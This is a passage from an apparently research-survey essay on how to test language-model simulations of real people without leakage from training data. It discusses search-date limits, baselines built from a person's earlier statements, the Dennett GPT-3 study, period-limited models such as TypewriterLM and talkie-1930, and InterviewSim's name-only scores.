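The researcher might then allow search but restrict it to pages dated before the interview. Paleka and colleagues show that this restriction is unreliable. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result had a listed date of 14 January but mentioned the prize. Site owners update pages without changing the listed date, and sidebars and comments show current news.

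Ranking is harder to fix, because today's search engine chooses the pages even if they are old. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, a connection that few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

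The same thing can happen when a researcher collects the minister's earlier interviews for the simulation. A search in December 2026 will probably favour her old remarks about banks, because the bank failure made them interesting. Hindsight would then shape what the simulation receives. It is safer to collect everything before the event, or to use a plain keyword search that was not trained on later data. Paleka and colleagues suggest keyword search but warn that it may find much worse material.

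Finally, the question can contain the answer. For example, "Why did you let the shareholders lose everything?" reveals what the person decided. The researcher should ask the question the interviewer asked before the person replied, and include only facts that were public on the morning of the interview.

### Waiting for the release date

Paleka and colleagues assume that a model knows nothing about events after its release date, apart from what later changes to the system prompt add. Most developers name each version and don't change its weights after release. The release date is most reliable as a limit for open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Pęzik and colleagues consider it less reliable for models available only through a company's servers, where outsiders can't inspect what is running. Qian and colleagues dropped one model from their study because they could not verify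 which version they were getting. A careful researcher would therefore use a downloaded model, or use a fixed version and record the date of every query.

Using only statements made after the cutoff makes the test small. If the minister has given 12 interviews since May, with five usable answers in each, the researcher has 60 items. A score of 70% on 60 items has a margin of error of about 12 points. The newest model always has the shortest record of later statements, so people have to wait longest to find out how good it is.

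Recording the predictions in advance would make the test stronger. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, propose storing the model's weights, prompts, input texts and forecasts with a timestamp before the texts to be predicted appear. In the minister's example, the researcher could publish the simulation's answers to likely questions the week before her budget speech. This would stop the researcher from rewording the prompt after the speech to improve the score.

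### When a new interview repeats an old answer

Even a perfectly timed test has a weakness that forecasts of elections or share prices mostly lack, because public figures repeat themselves. Journalists ask the minister the same questions, her staff want a consistent message, and she gives the same defence of her tax policy in dozens of interviews. Her answer in September is new text, but it may express an opinion she has held for years. If the training data include a 2023 interview in which she argued that the state should protect savers and never investors, the model can "predict" her decision about the bank by repeating what she said then.

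Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in InterviewSim. They built simulations from earlier interviews and tested them on later ones, but the same topics came up again, which may have inflated scores, particularly for simulations that used retrieval. Retrieval looks for the old answer closest to the new question, so it works well when the person repeats an earlier answer.

No later information has leaked in this case, and it is reasonable to forecast that the minister will repeat what she said last time. But the forecast doesn't show that the simulation understands her, because a search through her old interviews could produce the same one.

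A researcher can measure this by using the minister's own earlier statements as a baseline. For each new question, the researcher finds the earlier statement that best fits it and scores that statement against her new answer, exactly as if the simulation had produced it. The search should cover everything she said in public before the model's release, including statements missing from the prompt, because the model may have read those in pretraining. The search should use only the question, because picking the old statement closest to her new answer would make the choice depend on that answer, and the score would then show the most that repetition could achieve. The scoring should compare meaning and ignore style, or the baseline will beat the simulation simply because the old statement is in her real voice.

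Qian and colleagues used a similar control for economic data. Picking the value closest to last month's gave the right option for 47% of their numerical facts, so they left those facts out when measuring knowledge. The US Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months, then averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores only one third.

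Here is how the control might turn out for the minister's 60 answers, in a multiple-choice test with four options. The numbers are invented.

| | Answers | Simulation correct | Earlier statement correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| She repeated an old position | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| She said something else | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 42 (70%) | 36 (60%) |

The simulation's 70% looks much less impressive because the control, which quotes her old interviews, scores 60%. The simulation beat the control on nine questions and lost to it on three, so its lead could be luck. On the 24 questions that her record did not answer, guessing would get about six right, and the simulation's nine is not reliably better.

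Those 24 answers are a harsh test because they include every subject she changed her mind about. A simulation that fails on them may still be useful to someone who wants a quick summary of her positions. The control detects only the simplest kind of repetition. If she has taken a slightly harder line on immigration every year, a model can extend the trend, while her latest statement will be slightly out of date. Qian and colleagues note the same limitation in their data.

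### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

It might seem possible to measure memory by testing a simulation on the minister's statements from before the cutoff and from after it, then subtracting. The difference has two parts, however:

score before − score after = effect of memory + difference in difficulty

Subtracting the later score from the earlier one can't separate the effect of memory from a difference in question difficulty. If memory adds ten points to the earlier score, but the earlier questions are nine points harder, the difference will be one point and the simulation will appear to have little or no memory.

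Li, Tang and colleagues ran such a comparison and explained why it is inconclusive. In their test, a model reads machine learning papers up to a certain date and proposes five research ideas. A second model checks whether any of the ideas matches a paper from roughly the next four months. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74.36% of the earlier periods, which its training data might have covered, and in 72.76% of the later ones. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5.

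The interval includes both zero and an advantage of more than eight points, so the result does not show that memory had no effect. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the main problem would remain: the two periods differed in more than the model's exposure to them. They had different numbers of papers to read beforehand and to match afterwards, and perhaps topics of different difficulty. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore decline to call their test free of contamination.

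How vaguely a model words its forecasts can also affect its score. When another model rated the ideas for vagueness, the vaguest group matched a later paper about 41% of the time and the most specific group about 21%. A simulation that answers more vaguely about one period could therefore score higher on that period without having memorized anything from it.

The periods before and after the cutoff can differ even more for a politician. The minister may have been in opposition during the earlier one, when she could attack freely, and in office during the later one, when she has to be careful. Running the repeated-statement control on both periods gives a rough correction. If the simulation falls from 80% to 70% after the cutoff and the control falls from 71% to 60%, the later answers were harder to predict from her record, which could explain the whole drop. If the control had been 60% in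 both periods, memory would be the more likely explanation. Comparing two models with different cutoffs on the same questions, as with DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, removes the difference in difficulty but requires models of similar ability.

### Ten new questions for Daniel Dennett

A researcher can also obtain new statements by asking the person for them, as Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser did with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. Dennett gave them his digitised philosophical works, and in March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens.

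The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as the self, God and whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words before they generated the model's answers. The model's prompt was the question, labelled as coming from an interviewer, followed by Dennett's name. The researchers collected four answers to each question, discarded those that were too short and two others (one described Dennett in the third person and one was potentially offensive), and cut the rest to about the length of his, without selecting any for quality.

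Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also included four answers from the model. If the model imitated him perfectly, they would be guessing and would be right 20% of the time. They also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say or, if they were unlikely to know his work, what a real philosopher might say.

| Participants | Number | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
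|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Paid online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The blog readers did about as well as the experts. Most of the blog readers had advanced degrees in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The online participants scored 24%, which was not significantly different from guessing, and 83% of them had never heard of Dennett.

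Scores varied widely between questions. Experts did best, at 80% and 76%, on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Some participants later explained that Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used surnames. Those two results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model grasped his philosophy.

Experts did worst on the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a model answer claiming that some existing robots already have beliefs. That choice made sense, because Dennett's early work seems fairly generous in allowing beliefs to machines. He later told the researchers he wished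 he had added a sentence, since he did regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the game.

The model's answer was wrong as a prediction of what Dennett would write, but it arguably summarised his published views better than his own answer did. An expert who knows a person's published views will tend to favour a simulation that repeats them, so this kind of test can reward repetition even when the person has said something different.

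Schwitzgebel's blog post *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) describes an objection he heard from audiences that if the model was copying long passages from Dennett's books, the experts were only "mistaking Dennett for Dennett". The researchers checked for this cruder form of repetition in two ways.

First, they ran the answers through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, with the fine-tuning texts added to its database. It reported 5% similarity overall and marked no passage as similar to the fine-tuning texts. Scores under 10% to 15% are ordinary for original work. Because Turnitin's method is secret, they also searched for every string of six or more words that the model's 3,240 words of answers shared with the fine-tuning texts. They found 21, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question".

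These checks are good evidence that the model was not reciting, but much weaker evidence that it was not restating Dennett's ideas in other words. Turnitin is meant to detect paraphrases, but it looks for similar strings of words, and a one-paragraph restatement of a whole chapter might share none. On free will, eleven experts chose an answer from the model that distinguishes kinds of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. The researchers call this a standard talking point of compatibilists, philosophers who hold, as Dennett did, that free will is possible even if physical causes determine everything we do. A model could learn it from any of his books on the subject, or from an encyclopedia.

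It is also unclear how new Dennett's own answers were. The first commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether the team had compared them with his earlier work. The published paper makes that comparison for exact wording. Dennett's 745 words shared only a few long strings with the fine-tuning texts, most of them from the title of a famous paper about frogs' eyes. The model reused wording from those texts more often than Dennett did. Its answers contained 124 different five-word strings from them, about 38 per thousand words, and his contained 18, about 24 per thousand. But nobody measured how many of his ten answers restated a position he had already published. He was near the end of a long career, so nearly all of them could have.

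The repeated-statement control would have filled this gap. For each question, the researchers could have taken the best-fitting passage from Dennett's books, which they already had, cut it to the length of the other answers, and placed it among the options. If the experts had mistaken these old passages for his new answers as often as they mistook the model's, the model would have done no better than a good search of his books. A separate comparison of each model answer's position with Dennett's would have shown how often the model predicted his view, which the experts' success at picking out his real answer does not measure.

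Dennett's original answers can no longer provide a clean test, because the researchers posted them online with the study and later models may have been trained on them. Dennett died in 2024, so he cannot give new ones.

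## Can models trained only on old text test simulations of historical figures?

Dead people make no new statements to test a model on, but a researcher can train a date-limited model, whose training text ends before the person made the statements in the test. If that text ends in 1884, it can't include the statesman's refusal to sign the treaty in 1885, or anything biographers later wrote about it. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can do the same for a modern model, because its weights already contain information about later events. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed.

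### Building a model that stops in 1913

To build TypewriterLM, the model described in *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% came from Harvard's Institutional Books, and the rest included parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. They also made a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have brought in modern vocabulary. Then they trained the model from scratch, without building on any earlier model.

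This produces a base model, which can only continue a text. To answer questions reliably, it needs further training on example questions and answers, which modern people or AI models usually write. Luo and colleagues instead took every answer from documents written before the cutoff. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in its source passage, except for a short list of allowed words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit the answers, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the cutoff. The researchers then trained a copy of TypewriterLM on these examples to write questions for many more answers, and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs.

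Other teams rely more on modern material. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, took existing question-and-answer pairs and kept about 425,000 that GPT-4.1 rated as certain to contain nothing from after 1999. Such screening removes later facts but leaves modern phrasing and attitudes, which Luo and colleagues also count as leakage. It can also miss some facts. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only "timeless" examples, but under its instructions, a statement about React 18, software from 2022, counts as timeless because the fact will not go out of date. That statement would be a leak in a model with an earlier cutoff.

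In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train their model talkie-1930 to converse, then using Claude to grade its answers in further training. They acknowledge that the grading inevitably introduced some modern habits. An earlier version answered in listicles after this training.

### How later text gets in

Old documents often come with later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. This is a serious problem in the statesman's case, because his letters from the early 1880s first appeared in the collected works of 1905. Filtering by date of printing excludes these letters from an 1884 model's training data, while filtering by date of writing may let in the whole 1905 edition, including a preface about his resignation. The only safe method is to extract the early letters one by one.

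Catalogues also contain wrong or misleading dates. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's answers contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to serials that the catalogue had dated by the year the series began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 could enter the training data dated 1890. For modern web text, *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the date on which an archive saved each page. A page can't be newer than that date, though it may be much older.

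Levine and colleagues found that conventional software makes many mistakes when it turns scanned pages into text, while newer AI-based software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. They also used a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, but talkie-1930 can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite its training cutoff at the end of 1930.

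Even if every text in a collection is dated correctly, people later chose which papers to keep and digitise, so a model trained only on text up to 1884 could still learn from a selection made with hindsight.

Testing for leaks is difficult when a model remembers little. Luo and colleagues asked several models to describe and date well-known events from before and after their training cutoffs. A conversational version of TypewriterLM succeeded for only 0.1% of the events after 1913, but also for only 6.2% of the earlier ones. A model that fails to recall most of what it could have learned legitimately will also fail to reveal most leaks. The result for talkie-1930 is more reassuring. It succeeded for 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones, although it described 0.9% of the later ones correctly if errors in the year were ignored. But these were famous events, and the test would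 not detect a leaked account of one minister's resignation.

### The models that exist

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens of books from 1880 to 1914 | 1914 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700 to 1913 | 1913 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 |
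| ChronoGPT | About 1.5 billion | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion more in yearly stages | Every year from 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens for each model | Every year from 2013 to 2024 |

The largest date-limited model released so far appears to be talkie-1930. Its training text has less than 2% as many tokens as the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor in summer 2026 at about the level of GPT-3, but it does not seem to have come out by early December.

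Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B for historical research. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT are for financial forecasting, where a researcher may need a separate model for each year being predicted, with training text that ends just before that year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained the first ChronoGPT on text from before 2000 and then continued its training one year at a time. Each DatedGPT model was trained from scratch. Date-limited models also exist in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and models trained on it.

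None of the models in the table would give a clean test of the statesman, because every cutoff falls after his collected works were published. Luo and colleagues also tested TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Its cutoff is early enough, but it correctly described and dated none of the 394 earlier events in their test.

### Whether a modern model can pass for an old one

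Training a new model for each historical period would be expensive, so *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests two cheaper methods, prompting and fine-tuning.

They took passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914 and had GPT-4o continue them in the same style, after seeing either one or twenty passages from the period. They also had GPT-1914, a model they had trained themselves, continue the same passages. They then used a third model, trained to estimate when a text was written, to date the continuations and the real books. They compared the estimated dates using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and rises as they differ.

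GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one passage and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. Its continuations mostly seemed to come from the twenty-first century. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. But GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period.

A text can have the right style for 1913 and still contain later ideas, so the researchers also used human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. For example, writers then often blamed a fungus for beriberi, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency. The researchers turned each passage into a question and answer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of them at a time and tested it on the rest each time.

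Experts first judged whether individual answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned models. The experts found this difficult and often had to look up what people knew in 1914. In a second test, other experts tried to pick out a real passage shown alongside one answer from each of the three kinds of model.

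| Source | How often experts picked it as the real passage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| Real passage | 56% |

If the imitations had been perfect, experts would have picked the real passage about 25% of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on text from the period.

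The study gives good evidence that prompting these models was inadequate, but weaker evidence that a period model would do better. Neither test with human judges included GPT-1914, and the fine-tuned model matched it on the automatic test. GPT-1914 also wrote less coherent text, such as "the exposure must not exceed one second at least" in a passage about photography. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, which may imitate old prose better, but that would not remove their knowledge of later events.

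### Testing one person's later life

No published study appears to have used a date-limited model to predict what a particular person went on to write. For the statesman, the test could work like this:

1. **Choose a date in his life.** The cutoff should leave enough earlier letters to show his character and enough later ones to test. Suppose 320 of his letters date from before the end of 1884, and the other 80 begin with the treaty dispute in 1885.

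2. **Train two models.** They should have the same size and the same amount of text, but one should stop in 1884 and the other in 1910, five years after his collected works appeared.

3. **Check the cutoffs.** The researcher gives both models unfinished sentences about events on either side of 1884. He and colleagues tested ChronoGPT in this way with a sentence about the global economy in 2008. Every version with a cutoff up to 2007 continued it with "market", and every version from 2008 onwards with "crisis". A sentence such as "In 1885 he left the cabinet over" would test for knowledge of the statesman in particular.

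4. **Supply his letters up to the cutoff.** TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, fewer than 20 letters of 300 words, so the researcher would need retrieval or fine-tuning to use all 320. Both models should receive the same letters, without editors' notes.

5. **Ask about the later letters.** The best question is the letter he was answering, if it survives, because a person of the time wrote it. For a letter from 1888, the 1884 model also needs to know what had happened in between, so the researcher has to add newspaper reports printed before he wrote it.

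6. **Score the answers by probability.** The researcher offers four possible replies and counts the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. He and colleagues tested ChronoGPT's common sense in a similar way. The method works on a base model, so it avoids any leaks from conversational training. As before, the wrong replies should come from other politicians' letters.

The 1884 model should also answer the questions without his letters, to give a baseline for measuring what the letters add. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes talking to such a model as talking to the collective consciousness of an era rather than to any single person.

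With existing models, the easiest person to test would be someone who wrote a lot both before and after 1913. Winston Churchill, for example, was a Liberal minister in 1913 and joined a Conservative government in 1924. A researcher could give his speeches up to 1913 to versions of Ranke-4B with different cutoffs and have each predict what he said in the 1920s. The 1913 version should have no information about this later change of party, while the 1946 version was probably trained on text about it.

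### What a low score would mean

Suppose a large modern model gets 62% of the statesman's later replies right and the small 1884 model gets 36%, when guessing would get 25%. The modern model may have remembered many of the answers, but it may also be much better at judging character. The main objection to using date-limited models to measure contamination is that the gap in scores could come from either or both.

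The difference in ability is large. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene, Luo and colleagues found that talkie-1930 scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth the size of talkie-1930, scored 48.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third the size of talkie-1930, scored 65.9%. Bad scans are probably part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventionally scanned books reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

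Part of the gap also comes from testing period models in modern English. Luo and colleagues removed the HellaSwag questions that depended on modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite some of the rest in the style of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie-1930 barely changed, going from 51.2% to 52.3%. A period model would therefore be at less of a disadvantage in a test on the statesman's letters than in ordinary tests, although today's best models are far more capable than Qwen3-4B.

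He and colleagues treat a date-limited model's score as a lower bound on skill without leakage. They used ChronoGPT to choose shares based on news headlines, always using a version trained only on text from before the year being tested. ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio, which is the return divided by how much it fluctuates, was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two somewhat larger ordinary models. They conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent skill does not depend on leakage. The rest could come from hindsight or from the larger models' greater ability. A third ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored only 0.38, although its training data covered most of the test period.

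A high score from a model trained only on text up to 1884 would be good evidence that the statesman's letters can predict his later views, but a low score would not show that the modern model succeeded by memorization.

### Comparing cutoffs within one family

Comparing models that differ only in their training cutoffs partly answers the objection. Yan and colleagues did this with DatedGPT and 61,290 company news headlines from 2014 to 2024. They rated each headline with a model whose training data ended before the headline's year, and also with the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a headline's rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283% higher for the earlier models and 0.330% higher for the 2024 model. In a further analysis, the 2024 model's ratings contained significant information about returns that the earlier models' ratings did not.

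The DatedGPT models can be compared fairly cleanly because they are the same size and were trained on about the same amount of text. Their average scores on general tests ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8. ChronoGPT is less suitable because its later versions were trained on more text and are better at following instructions, so a difference between two versions reflects both knowledge and ability.

The two teams also disagree about how much hindsight matters. He and colleagues found that the latest ChronoGPT was not the best at predicting earlier years, and concluded that lookahead bias was modest. Yan and colleagues also found no advantage for the latest ChronoGPT, but they think this reflects the model's weak performance overall. If they are right, tests of a small model can miss a bias that would be large in a more capable one.

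For the statesman, a control person would help to separate memory from ability. Suppose the same models also answer questions about a shipping clerk who left as many letters as the statesman, none of them ever printed. The researcher supplies 320 of the clerk's letters and asks about the other 80, as with the statesman. These scores are invented:

| Model | Statesman | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 1884 cutoff | 36% | 34% |
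| Small model, 1910 cutoff | 43% | 35% |
| Large modern model | 62% | 48% |

Moving the cutoff to 1910 adds 7 points for the statesman and 1 for the clerk, so about 6 points probably come from text about the statesman. The large modern model beats the 1884 model by 26 points on the statesman and 14 on the clerk. The 14 points roughly measure its greater ability, and the other 12 could come from what it learned about the statesman.

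The 12 points are twice the estimate from the small family, which is plausible because larger models memorize more of their training text. But greater ability may also help more with the statesman's letters than with the clerk's, and the results from the small models don't rule this out. With only 80 questions about each man, the 6-point difference could easily be luck.

A larger family would give a better estimate, and one pair of 13-billion-parameter models already exists. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie-1930 with the same design and amount of computing, but on recent web pages. A researcher could give both models a politician's speeches up to 1930 and compare their predictions of later ones. The twin would probably do better even on people absent from its training data, because web pages contain no scanning errors, so this test would also need a control like the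 clerk.

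## What do published simulations of real people show once prior knowledge is counted?

Nearly all published simulations of real people use ordinary models, whose training data may already cover those people. To reinterpret one of these results, we have to work out how well the model would have done without the researchers' material, and then how well it would have done without the person's name.

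### What the interviews added in InterviewSim

InterviewSim is the largest of these tests and reports the most baselines. Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interview transcripts, about 11,500 hours of talk, from 1,000 public personalities, including actors, musicians, athletes and scientists. They turned these into 671,424 question-answer pairs. GPT-4.1 was the simulator throughout, and the test used the newest 20% of each person's transcripts. The main comparison covers 100 people, each with more than 1,000 earlier answers, and 30,355 test questions.

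GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately judged the written answers. The multiple-choice questions could be scored without a judge. For those questions, a model reduced each interview answer to a single fact, then wrote wrong options that reversed the fact, nearly matched it or stated a believable misconception.

| Measure | Name only | 100 retrieved answers | 1,000 answers in date order |
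|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 85.9% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Content similarity (1 to 5), GPT-4o | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.34 |
| Content similarity, Claude | 2.21 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Content similarity, Gemini | 2.60 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| Contradictions (lower is better), GPT-4o | 7.10% | 6.27% | 5.72% |
| Contradictions, Claude | 19.88% | 14.85% | 12.44% |
| Contradictions, Gemini | 16.27% | 12.57% | 10.43% |
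| Personality match, GPT-4o | 71.0% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| Personality match, Claude | 71.8% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
| Personality match, Gemini | 79.4% | 84.0% | 69.8% |

The interviews can account only for the difference between the first column and the others. On multiple-choice questions, adding 1,000 interview answers raised accuracy by 3.4 points, which removed about a quarter of the mistakes. A developer could truthfully advertise a simulation that answers 89% of questions about a celebrity correctly, but the same model answers 86% correctly when given only the name.

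The interviews helped most with contradictions. Claude's count of contradictions fell by more than a third when the simulation had 1,000 interview answers. GPT-4o counted far fewer contradictions in the same simulated responses and showed a smaller improvement. Some errors remained even with relevant interviews in the prompt. One person planned to mark a milestone birthday by gathering hundreds of friends, who might give a comic roast. The simulation, with 100 retrieved answers, proposed dinner with family and a few close friends, which is what most people might say.

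A content score of 3 means some overlap with key information missing, and 2 means limited overlap. Retrieval raised the average by 0.25 to 0.40, depending on the judge, but no version of the simulation reached 3 in Claude's ratings. Personality match was the least stable result. Using 1,000 interview answers improved the match by 4.6 points with GPT-4o as judge, but made it 9.6 points worse than the name alone with Gemini as judge.

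### Why the name alone scores 86%

GPT-4.1 may know these people well, or the questions may be easy even for a model that knows nothing about them. The interview dates help rule out one version of the first explanation.

Li and colleagues originally described their interviews as mostly from 2015 to 2024, and GPT-4.1's cutoff is 1 June 2024, so the model could have read many of the transcripts. But the test uses each person's newest interviews. In an appendix on memorization, Li and colleagues count 2,794 test items from before the cutoff and 27,561 from after it. Suppose GPT-4.1 had memorized all the earlier interviews and got every one of those 2,794 items right. To reach 85.9% overall, it would still need this score on the later items:

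(0.859 × 30,355 − 2,794) / 27,561 ≈ 84.5%

The calculation is approximate because the published score averages over people, not items. Still, it shows that memory of the test interviews can't explain the high baseline unless the model was trained on a lot of later text. That is possible for interviews given before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but it is unlikely to account for most of the score.

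Memory of the person is still a possible explanation, because people repeat themselves in interviews and the model can answer from an older version. The appendix reports how much the interviews added to the name-only score before and after the cutoff, but not the name-only score itself, so it doesn't settle how much memory matters. A sharp fall in that score after the cutoff would have been a sign of memory, although harder questions after the cutoff could also cause a fall.

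Several other results suggest that many of the questions are easy. Li and colleagues sorted all 1,000 people into ten groups by the number of interview answers available for building the simulation. If the model relied on what it had read about each person, the name-only score should be higher for people who talk to the press a lot. It was 87.0% for the group with the fewest answers (74 on average) and 85.6% for the group with the most (1,375 on average). The number of answers is a crude measure of fame, since a very famous person may give few interviews, but an effect of memory should still have appeared across the ten groups, and it did not.

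The wrong options also give clues. With three options, the name-only prompt scored 88.2% when the correct option was the longest and 80.2% when it was not. Its overall score on those questions was 85.4%, which implies that the correct option was the longest about 65% of the time:

0.65 × 88.2% + 0.35 × 80.2% ≈ 85.4%

The figures for an interview-based prompt imply an even larger share. Always choosing the longest option, without reading the question, would score about 65%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The name-only score was 85.5% with four options, about the same as with three, although a fourth option should make a test harder for a model that is partly guessing.

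The format may also help the model. The test puts all the questions from one interview into a single prompt, together with information about that interview, so one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, if question 2 asks whether a singer has ever performed with a relative and question 4 asks what she learned from touring with her sister, the model can answer question 2 without remembering anything about her.

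Adding a Wikipedia profile to the prompt left the multiple-choice score at 86.0%, and adding up to 10,000 characters of the Wikipedia article left it at 85.9%. These results fit both explanations, because the added text wouldn't help if GPT-4.1 already knew what Wikipedia says about these people, or if the questions didn't depend on knowing who the person was.

The multiple-choice prompt tells the model to use only the information provided and no outside knowledge. In the name-only version, that information is just a name and the text of the questions, so the instruction can't have made much difference unless the questions are very easy. Li, Wang and colleagues found that such instructions work only partly. The model also replies only with letters, so there is no reasoning to inspect.

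### Asking the question without the name

A third condition would separate the two explanations. The researcher gives the model the question and the options, but no name, profile or interviews. InterviewSim has no such condition. These invented results show what it could reveal:

| Prompt | If the questions are easy | If the model knows the person |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80% | 45% |
| Question and name | 86% | 86% |
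| Question, name and 1,000 interview answers | 89% | 89% |

In the middle column, the name adds 6 points and the interviews add 3, so the test mostly measures common sense and the ability to spot bad options. In the last column, the name adds 41 points, and almost all of the simulation's information about the person comes from pretraining. The published scores cover only the last two rows, which are the same in both columns.

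The distinction matters when the method is used on a private person. If the questions are easy, a simulation of the unpublished weaver could also score 80% or more on a test of this kind, and we would learn almost nothing about her from the score. If the model's score depends on knowing the person, her simulation would start from 45%, and nobody has measured how far 1,000 of her own answers would raise it.

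Leaving out a person's name does not always hide who they are. One example question in the paper is whether Jon Chu tested "you and Cynthia" together for a chemistry read. Chu directed the film *Wicked*, and Cynthia Erivo was one of its two leads, so a model can easily identify "you". As with anonymized letters, questions that reveal the person's identity would need a separate score.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether models can predict a judge's decision, with a better-designed control for easy questions. The researchers summarise each judge's past opinions as a profile of 14 numbers describing how the judge approaches the law. The model sees a case with or without the profile, and never sees the judge's name. For each case, the test includes the author of the court's opinion and a dissenter, who reached opposite answers. Without the profile, the prompts for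 the two judges are identical. A model that gives the same answer for both is right once, and one that answers at random is right half the time on average. The baseline is therefore 50%, however easy the case is and however well the model remembers the ruling.

InterviewSim could use the same method. Interviewers ask many actors whether they read their reviews, so a researcher could pair an actor who always does with one who never does and offer the same two options for both. The score without names would be 50%, any rise after adding the names would measure what the model already knew about the actors, and any further rise would come from the interviews. Finding enough pairs would be hard, and the method can't be used for questions that only one person has been asked.

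In the judges' test, a model may still recall who wrote the dissent in a famous case and recognise that judge from the profile. Part of the gain from the profile would then come from memory.

### More authentic than the real answers

Li and colleagues at least compare each answer with what the person said, whereas other studies rely mainly on whether an answer seems right to people. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the *Question Time* experiment. GPT-4 Turbo imitated 112 politicians, journalists, business people and other public figures, and 948 British adults found the imitations more authentic than the panellists' real answers.

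For each question, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo only the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone. They dropped seven speakers who had no Wikipedia page, so everyone in the test was famous enough for the model to have read about them. The broadcasts date from 2020 and 2021, well before the model's training ended, so its training data could have included reports of what the speakers said on air and what they did afterwards.

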